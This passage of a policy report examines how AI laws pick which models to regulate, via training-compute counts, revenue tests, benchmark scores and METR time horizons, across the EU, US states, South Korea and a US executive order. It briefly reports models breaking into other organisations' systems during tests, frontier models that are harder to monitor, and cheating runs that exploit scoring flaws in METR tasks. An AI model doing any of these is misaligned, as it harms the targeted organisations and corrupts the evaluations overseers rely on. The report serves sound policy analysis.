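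A different company that trains its own small model on the large one's outputs is harder to catch. PPC Land reports that providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose generating the outputs takes 10²³ operations and training on them takes 5 × 10²². The total of 1.5 × 10²³ makes the model general-purpose if it is versatile, but it is less than a sixtieth of the second threshold. The original model's much larger training compute presumably doesn't count, because another company used it.

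The Commission could designate the small model if it matched the most advanced models, but would find this difficult if the small model were a year behind them, even if it had every dangerous ability they had a year earlier.

A company that directly modifies a large model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests would normally take a tiny fraction of that. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it is mainly meant for the future.

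### Measuring generality and capability directly

The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, has published studies by outside researchers on alternatives to compute. They do not necessarily reflect the Commission's own position. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose to measure generality itself. They divide it into four cognitive domains:

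- attention and scanning
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues use a method called Annotated Demand Levels, which rates how much of each ability a test question requires. A model's right and wrong answers then indicate its level in each domain, and a formula combines the levels into a single measure of generality. The researchers tried the method on existing models and made recommendations for choosing a threshold.

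Such a test could replace the assumption that a model is general because it is large and produces language. As with the Hendrycks score, someone would still have to decide how to weight the domains. The biology model would probably score low for generality and so still not be covered.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) addresses the second tier. A direct test of capability would be more useful there, because it could identify a distilled model that had matched frontier models using little compute.

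A third study proposes measuring "reach", the number of people who use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach makes sense for risks that grow with the audience, such as mass manipulation, but is a poor guide to cyberattacks or weapons, where one user may be enough. Reach is already a factor in designation under the Act, since Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

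The Commission has said it may consider benchmarks for the first tier in future, and the Act already lets it add them for the second.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate models. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

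The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties.

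In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, as in the Hugging Face incident in July. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

The Act may not cover evaluations inside a laboratory, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. The Commission can reply that it considers a model's life to begin with the main training run, and that providers must give notice of some models before training ends. It also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A court might have to decide whether any of these points brings a laboratory evaluation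 under the Act.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. No action on these incidents beyond requests for information had been reported.

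Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

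## Training compute as a threshold

The EU sets thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, while lawmakers in the United States and South Korea have mostly chosen 10²⁶. Such a threshold becomes hard to interpret within a few years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

### Counting the operations

A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations. This gives a rule of thumb:

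training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10¹¹ and 1.56 × 10¹³ gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its training compute is therefore above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶.

A cloud company that rents out the chips may know neither number, but it can estimate the total from its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations if they run for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed.

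Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a broad dataset. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Since then, developers have put much more effort into the stage after pre-training, where they train models to reason. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute this takes, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) finds too little public data to estimate even a trend. A count limited to pre-training would now leave out an important part of training.

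Hooker (2024) complains in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the early rules left such choices open. One of her examples is the "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the model. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion of them per token performs about a tenth of the operations that the rule of thumb gives for its full size. This roughly tenfold difference is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds. She also asks how to count an ensemble, in which a developer trains several models separately and then combines them. Counting only one of them would understate what the combination can do.

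### Why regulators like compute

Compute is easy to calculate and a cloud provider can check it, as described earlier, but it is useful as a threshold only if it tracks what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that it does. The paper combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within three generations of Meta's Llama family, each trained with one recipe at different sizes, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This slope is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 models.

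A compute threshold is hard to dodge because a developer who trains with less compute to stay under it will get a weaker model, unless training methods also improve. Heim and Koessler regard better training methods as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction seems fair to developers, but the regulator has the same problem either way, because a model trained below the threshold can now have dangerous abilities that used to require more compute.

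Other laws also use simple counts to decide what should be examined for risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, even though having that many users doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

The choice of threshold depends partly on which models a regulator wants to examine. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold therefore covered existing models, while the American threshold was meant for the next generation. By July of that year, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶.

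### Hooker's case against

Hooker calls compute thresholds "shortsighted". She points out that no government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. If they can't predict that, a regulator can't know that danger begins at 10²⁶.

She notes that small models often beat much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

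This comparison overstates her point, though, because it uses the models' size rather than their training compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴. The better model still used less compute, but only by a factor of about five.

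Hooker also notes that training compute does not reflect safety training. Two models trained with the same number of operations fall on the same side of the threshold, even if only one has been trained to refuse harmful requests. This matters less if crossing the threshold only leads to a closer look, which would reveal the difference.

She would replace the fixed figure with one that adjusts each year to cover a certain percentile of new models, and would combine it with other measures in a risk index. A percentile keeps the number of covered models manageable. But it has the same weakness as the EU's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, because a dangerous model would no longer be covered once enough better ones existed.

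Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds, which is to find models worth examining. They also expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, if at all, but estimates published since then make that look optimistic.

### How fast a threshold decays

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* every year, a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations today will require 10²⁵ after log 10 ÷ log *r* years. That is about 2.1 years if *r* is 3 and about 1.3 years if *r* is 6.

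The older estimate of 3 comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023 and concerns pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, including a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ho and colleagues estimate 6, with a range from 1 (no decline) to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 or 60 from models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how it averages the results.

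| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Study of models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 year |
| MIRI, lower and higher results | 16 and 60 times | 10 and 7 months |

The numbers differ partly because the researchers measured different things. MIRI's method tracks, over time, the smallest amount of compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. This "catch-up" rate is close to what a regulator needs to know, because a threshold fails when followers can use much less compute to reproduce what once took a very large training run. Ho and colleagues studied models at the frontier of capability and excluded distilled ones.

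All of these estimates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' result depends on how much extra compute improves capability, which they could measure only in the Llama models. The first two generations imply a 4- or 5-fold fall each year, and the third implies a 20-fold fall. MIRI often fits a trend line to only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that this kind of analysis has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. MIRI expects roughly a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

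Anson Ho, who led the *Rosetta Stone* paper and wrote Epoch AI's review, also doubts that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale. In one experiment, a modern design needed 6 times less compute than an older one in a small training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If this holds generally, efficiency measured on small models is a poor guide to models trained with about 10²⁶ operations. His best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times.

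Even the slower rates are a problem for a law that sets a fixed threshold. Suppose a regulator chose 10²⁶ in October 2023 and wanted the threshold to track the same level of capability for three years. If the compute needed for that capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10²⁴. If it fell by a factor of 6, the threshold would have to be 4.6 × 10²³. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of that size costs about $320,000, which many universities and small companies could afford.

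A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Many will be far behind the best models of the day. A regulator with a small staff would want to raise the threshold, and one worried about cheap copies of dangerous models would want to lower it. Heim and Koessler accept both reasons and conclude that the right direction isn't obvious in advance. It depends on whether society has adapted to the older capabilities.

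### What the count leaves out

A model also uses compute each time it runs. Its developer can have it reason for longer, or generate many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the American order of 2023, the EU's presumption of systemic risk and the UK's voluntary approach do not address this use of compute. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute for each answer.

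This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model at GPT-4's level is unlikely to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute per answer, because gains level off until researchers find better ways to use it. It also explains why regulators can't simply add the compute used to run a model to the total. The same model might answer one user in a second and work all night for another, so the rule would have to classify uses as well as models.

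Distillation is another gap. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute used to train the original. The EU's second tier could miss a distilled model because the original model's training presumably doesn't count. A law that did count it would give every small model trained on a chatbot's answers a huge compute total.

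GPT-5 shows that the most advanced developers can also train a newer model with less compute. In September 2025, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have used a smaller base model and put more work into training it after the first run. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their average slope implies that a gain of that size would take about 28 times as much compute if the training recipe stayed the same.

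Some of the improvement came from letting GPT-5 reason at length before answering, and that compute is also not included in the training count. A threshold between the two models would have covered the weaker one and missed the stronger. This is only one reversal, and developers may return to larger training runs as they build more data centres. But a rule meant for frontier models can't rely on each new model using more training compute than the last.

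### Compute and revenue tests in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first prominent rule to use a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to tell the government if they planned to train a model above that threshold, report how they protected its weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. The biology model that falls outside the EU's Act, at 10²⁴ operations, would have been well above it. Hooker pointed out that developers could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. She also noted that one protein model had exceeded it sixfold without seeming much riskier than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes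 sense, since data quality matters more for specialised biological tools and many laboratories can afford to train them.

California's SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold but broadened what counts toward it to include compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) and other substantial changes. Any developer above the threshold must publish certain information about a new frontier model. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

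New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, which closed part of the distillation gap. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect in January 2027.

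Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in February 2026. It covers a model that passes either 10²⁶ operations or $100 million in compute costs. The first version of New York's bill required both, so its effective compute threshold would have risen each year as chips got cheaper and $100 million bought more operations. The Illinois threshold can't rise above 10²⁶ operations, because passing that number is enough for a model to be covered.

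The Illinois bill is unusual because developers benefit from exceeding its compute threshold. Developers of frontier models would not be liable for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do $1 billion of damage to property, if they had published a safety protocol and report, followed the protocol, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers of smaller models would get no such protection. A developer just below the 10²⁶ threshold might therefore want to use more compute, whereas most critics worry that developers will game a threshold by staying below it.

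South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. A separate rule requires foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if they pass certain levels of revenue or daily users.

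| Rule | Compute test | Money test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequence models | None | Revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later training | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 3444 as introduced | 10²⁶ | Or $100 million in compute costs | Bill |
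| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with further conditions | Revenue or users, for appointing a representative | In force |

The agreement on 10²⁶ makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several jurisdictions. It is weak evidence that the number is right, since later drafters had the American order to work from. By the estimates above, 10²⁶ operations also produce a considerably more capable model now than they would have in 2023, so lawmakers who copied the figure set their threshold at a higher level of capability than the order did.

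### Using compute only to select models

Heim and Koessler want compute used only to pick out models for closer testing. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that 166 experts were divided over what role compute should play, but widely agreed that it should not be used alone to judge a risk unacceptable. By that standard, the Sanders–Casar pause at 10²⁵ relies far too heavily on compute, but a duty to register does not. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registration has little downside, and that compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can test models well themselves.

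Advocates of a pause disagree about which measure should be the primary threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute because evaluations can't cover every risk from an advanced model. Evaluations also require a trained model, so they come too late if training itself is dangerous. The disagreement is about how bad the worst case is. Someone who fears losing control of a model during training will accept a threshold that also stops many harmless ones.

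When a compute threshold is used to decide which models to test, testing can clear harmless models above it, but no one is required to test dangerous models below it. The faster the threshold goes out of date, the more dangerous models it will miss, so a regulator who relies on one should set it low. A power like the European Commission's to designate models below the threshold also helps.

Regulators could also cover models that fall below a compute threshold by regulating the company that develops them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The rules would apply to a developer based on a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, and would then cover its activities as a whole. OpenAI would have stayed covered when it moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, regardless of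 how many operations it used to train each model. Such rules could also cover a company's security against theft and the models it uses only internally.

Spending is probably a better trigger than revenue. A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and under California's law it would escape the heavier duties until its revenue passed the threshold. But a company-based rule would still miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model from a large one, because the firm would fall below any plausible threshold for spending, revenue or compute.

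## Benchmark scores as thresholds

A threshold set at a benchmark score could cover a distilled model that falls below every compute threshold, but lawmakers would have to choose the test. The test could be a single hard benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

### A single hard test

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems published by Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

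Models are supposed to cross a threshold once they become capable enough, so this speed isn't a defect in itself. But a legislature that in July 2025 chose a score of 50% as a sign of exceptional ability might still have been debating the bill when Astra scored nearly twice that. The law would also have to specify a harness, because Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on which one was used.

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, so a threshold of 50% would have meant solving 22 of them, compared with 25 on the old set. If the law named the old version, the regulator would have to enforce a test that its publisher had found faulty. If the law named the latest version instead, a private organisation could move a legal threshold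 by editing its questions.

A mathematics score is also only loosely connected to danger. A model could fail every problem in Tier 4 and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

### Mistakes in the test

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real bugs in open-source software a model can fix, using automatic tests to check each fix. The set is called "Verified" because OpenAI hired software developers in 2024 to remove unfair problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit showing that many unfair problems remained.

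The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that fixed all 500 bugs correctly might score as little as 84%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores. A rule with a 90% threshold might therefore cover a model that remembered the expected answers but not a model that was better at programming.

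OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI had a stake in this conclusion because it competes on such scores, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. Another audit in 2026 found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, so a regulator can't avoid the problem just by choosing a newer test. If a score triggered expensive duties, developers' lawyers would look for such faults too.

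### A combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one test. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where:

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

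When a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, the expected score is 50%. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, and one with a capability of 160 should score about 88%.

C, D and a are not known in advance, so a computer finds the values that together best match all the published scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. When one benchmark becomes saturated, harder ones can still separate the leading models.

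On this index, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and Astra scores 167. Epoch AI finds that the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a model would cross a threshold set ten points above the current best score in about nine months. This pace is easier to plan for than the sudden rise on FrontierMath.

Adding or removing a benchmark can change the scores of existing models. OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's figures and 142.7 in a later one. Under a threshold of 142.5, o1 would have been exempt at first and covered later. A law could avoid this by fixing each model's score on its release date, though two identical models released a month apart might then get different scores.

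Like Hendrycks and colleagues' total score, the index also hides uneven abilities. A model that was good at hacking but poor at everything else could have a modest overall score. The index is therefore best used, as training compute is, to choose which models to examine.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in units that are easier to understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

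1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours.
2. It gives the model a harness and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks.
3. The model attempts each task in a larger set six times. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
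4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and an AI agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The people METR pays are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

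The 50% figure is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help a criminal only with the tasks that had mixed results.

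A new set of tasks can also change a model's estimated horizon. METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's rose to 3 hours 34 minutes, so the model would have crossed a three-hour threshold without changing. METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the margins of error of the old ones, which is reassuring for research but also shows how wide those margins are.

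### An eight-hour rule

The table shows which models a law would have covered if it applied to every model with a 50% horizon of at least eight hours, roughly a working day. The first three values come from METR's January 2026 estimates, before a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | When METR first listed it | 50% horizon | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
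| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 | No horizon listed | Unknown | Unknown |

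Of these models, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been the first to cross the threshold, in February 2026. The last row is a bigger problem for a regulator. Claude Opus 4.7 was probably above the threshold, since its predecessor was well above it, but a legal duty could hardly depend on a guess. METR says that it has limited capacity and may skip a release entirely, and that an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. The law would have to require someone to test every plausible model.

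A rule could instead use an 80% success rate. METR's curve implies that

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^s

where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of four to one. If s is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If s is 0.6, it is about a tenth. With these values, Claude Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of three hours or about 1 hour 12 minutes, and an eight-hour rule at 80% would not cover it.

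To be covered, a model would need a 50% horizon of 32 hours in the first case or about 80 hours in the second. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, a rule that used the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon would start to apply eight months later in the first case and 14 months later in the second.

Which success rate a threshold should use depends on the danger. Someone trying to break into a network can tell when an attack has worked and try again after a failure, so even a 50% success rate is worrying. A company that wants AI to run research without supervision needs a higher rate. METR does not report a 99% time horizon because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

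### Where the scale runs out

METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says its original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is beyond the range tested, and a few results can shift the estimate greatly.

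GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example. METR's estimates of its 50% horizon range from 11.3 hours, if every cheating run counts as a failure, to more than 270 hours, if those runs count as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust. The eight-hour rule would cover the model either way, but coverage under a 12-hour rule would depend on how the regulator scored cheating.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring whether a model can do the intended work. In a safety rule, however, it would give a model that cheated more often a shorter horizon and perhaps exempt it from the rule. A regulator would probably do better to count cheating separately and treat frequent cheating as a reason for closer inspection.

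A regulator could get more use out of the same tasks by setting the threshold at an 80% success rate and a shorter horizon. If s is 1, a two-hour horizon at 80% corresponds to eight hours at 50%, so as models improve, the 80% horizon will stay within the range of task lengths for longer than the 50% horizon. This only postpones the problem, because someone will eventually have to pay people to complete tasks that take weeks.

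Even a precise horizon would apply only to the kind of work METR tests. METR later found that horizons in other domains grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Regulators applying a law based on METR's tasks would learn little about a model's ability to design a pathogen.

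### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that uses a benchmark as a threshold, but only for cyber capability. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains three main provisions:

- **The threshold:** Federal agencies must develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
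- **The framework:** Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.
- **The limit:** Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final version defines a covered frontier model only by its cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review programme could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

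The administration reported on 3 August that its framework for testing AI models was finished. It had classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The framework itself was unclassified, but the administration would not publish it either, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

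More evidence comes from a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy, which wants the government to publish the framework. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found but provided an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. One record is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. In another 28, dated from June to September, the government told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

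Officials had therefore treated at least one model as covered, apparently before they finished the framework. The index does not name the model or give its score or the threshold. The exemptions the government cited for withholding the framework include one for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

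### A secret test and a known rule

Keeping a cyber benchmark secret has advantages. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, and such training was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified.

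These are stronger reasons to hide the questions than to hide what the test measures. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the benchmark with export controls, under which the government publishes technical limits, such as encryption key length, but keeps its assessment methods secret. She argues that developers should be able to predict before a training run ends whether their model will face review.

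A developer who knows only that the threshold is 70% on a secret test can't tell whether a planned model will reach it. Besides publishing the pass mark, the NSA would need to describe the abilities it tests and release some sample tasks, perhaps ones it no longer uses. Candidates for a driving theory test likewise know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions.

The order partly makes up for the secrecy by letting a developer ask whether an unfinished model is covered. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer who guesses wrong should face no penalty. De Mooy doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice. While officials were developing it, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Other companies may have concluded that cooperation was safer. Greater pressure to take part strengthens their case for knowing the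 threshold.

Outsiders also have few ways to check the NSA's results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with the right security clearances assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would let experts catch a faulty test without making its questions public.

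Other sources of independent evidence have weakened. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test Astra before its release.

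The secrecy affects open-source developers more than large companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. Developers who publish a model's weights also have a greater need to know the threshold before release, because they cannot recall the copies if the NSA later decides that the model is covered, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can still restrict access.

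## Dangerous-capability thresholds in company frameworks and codes

The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are public, unlike the NSA's classified cyber benchmark. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies.

Toby Shevlane and colleagues at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits set out much of the reasoning behind these thresholds in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, acquiring weapons, deceiving people and developing AI. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if it has the abilities to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful aims of its own. Testers can then assess what a model can do without first predicting who will get hold of it.

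Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous-capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### How a company builds a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

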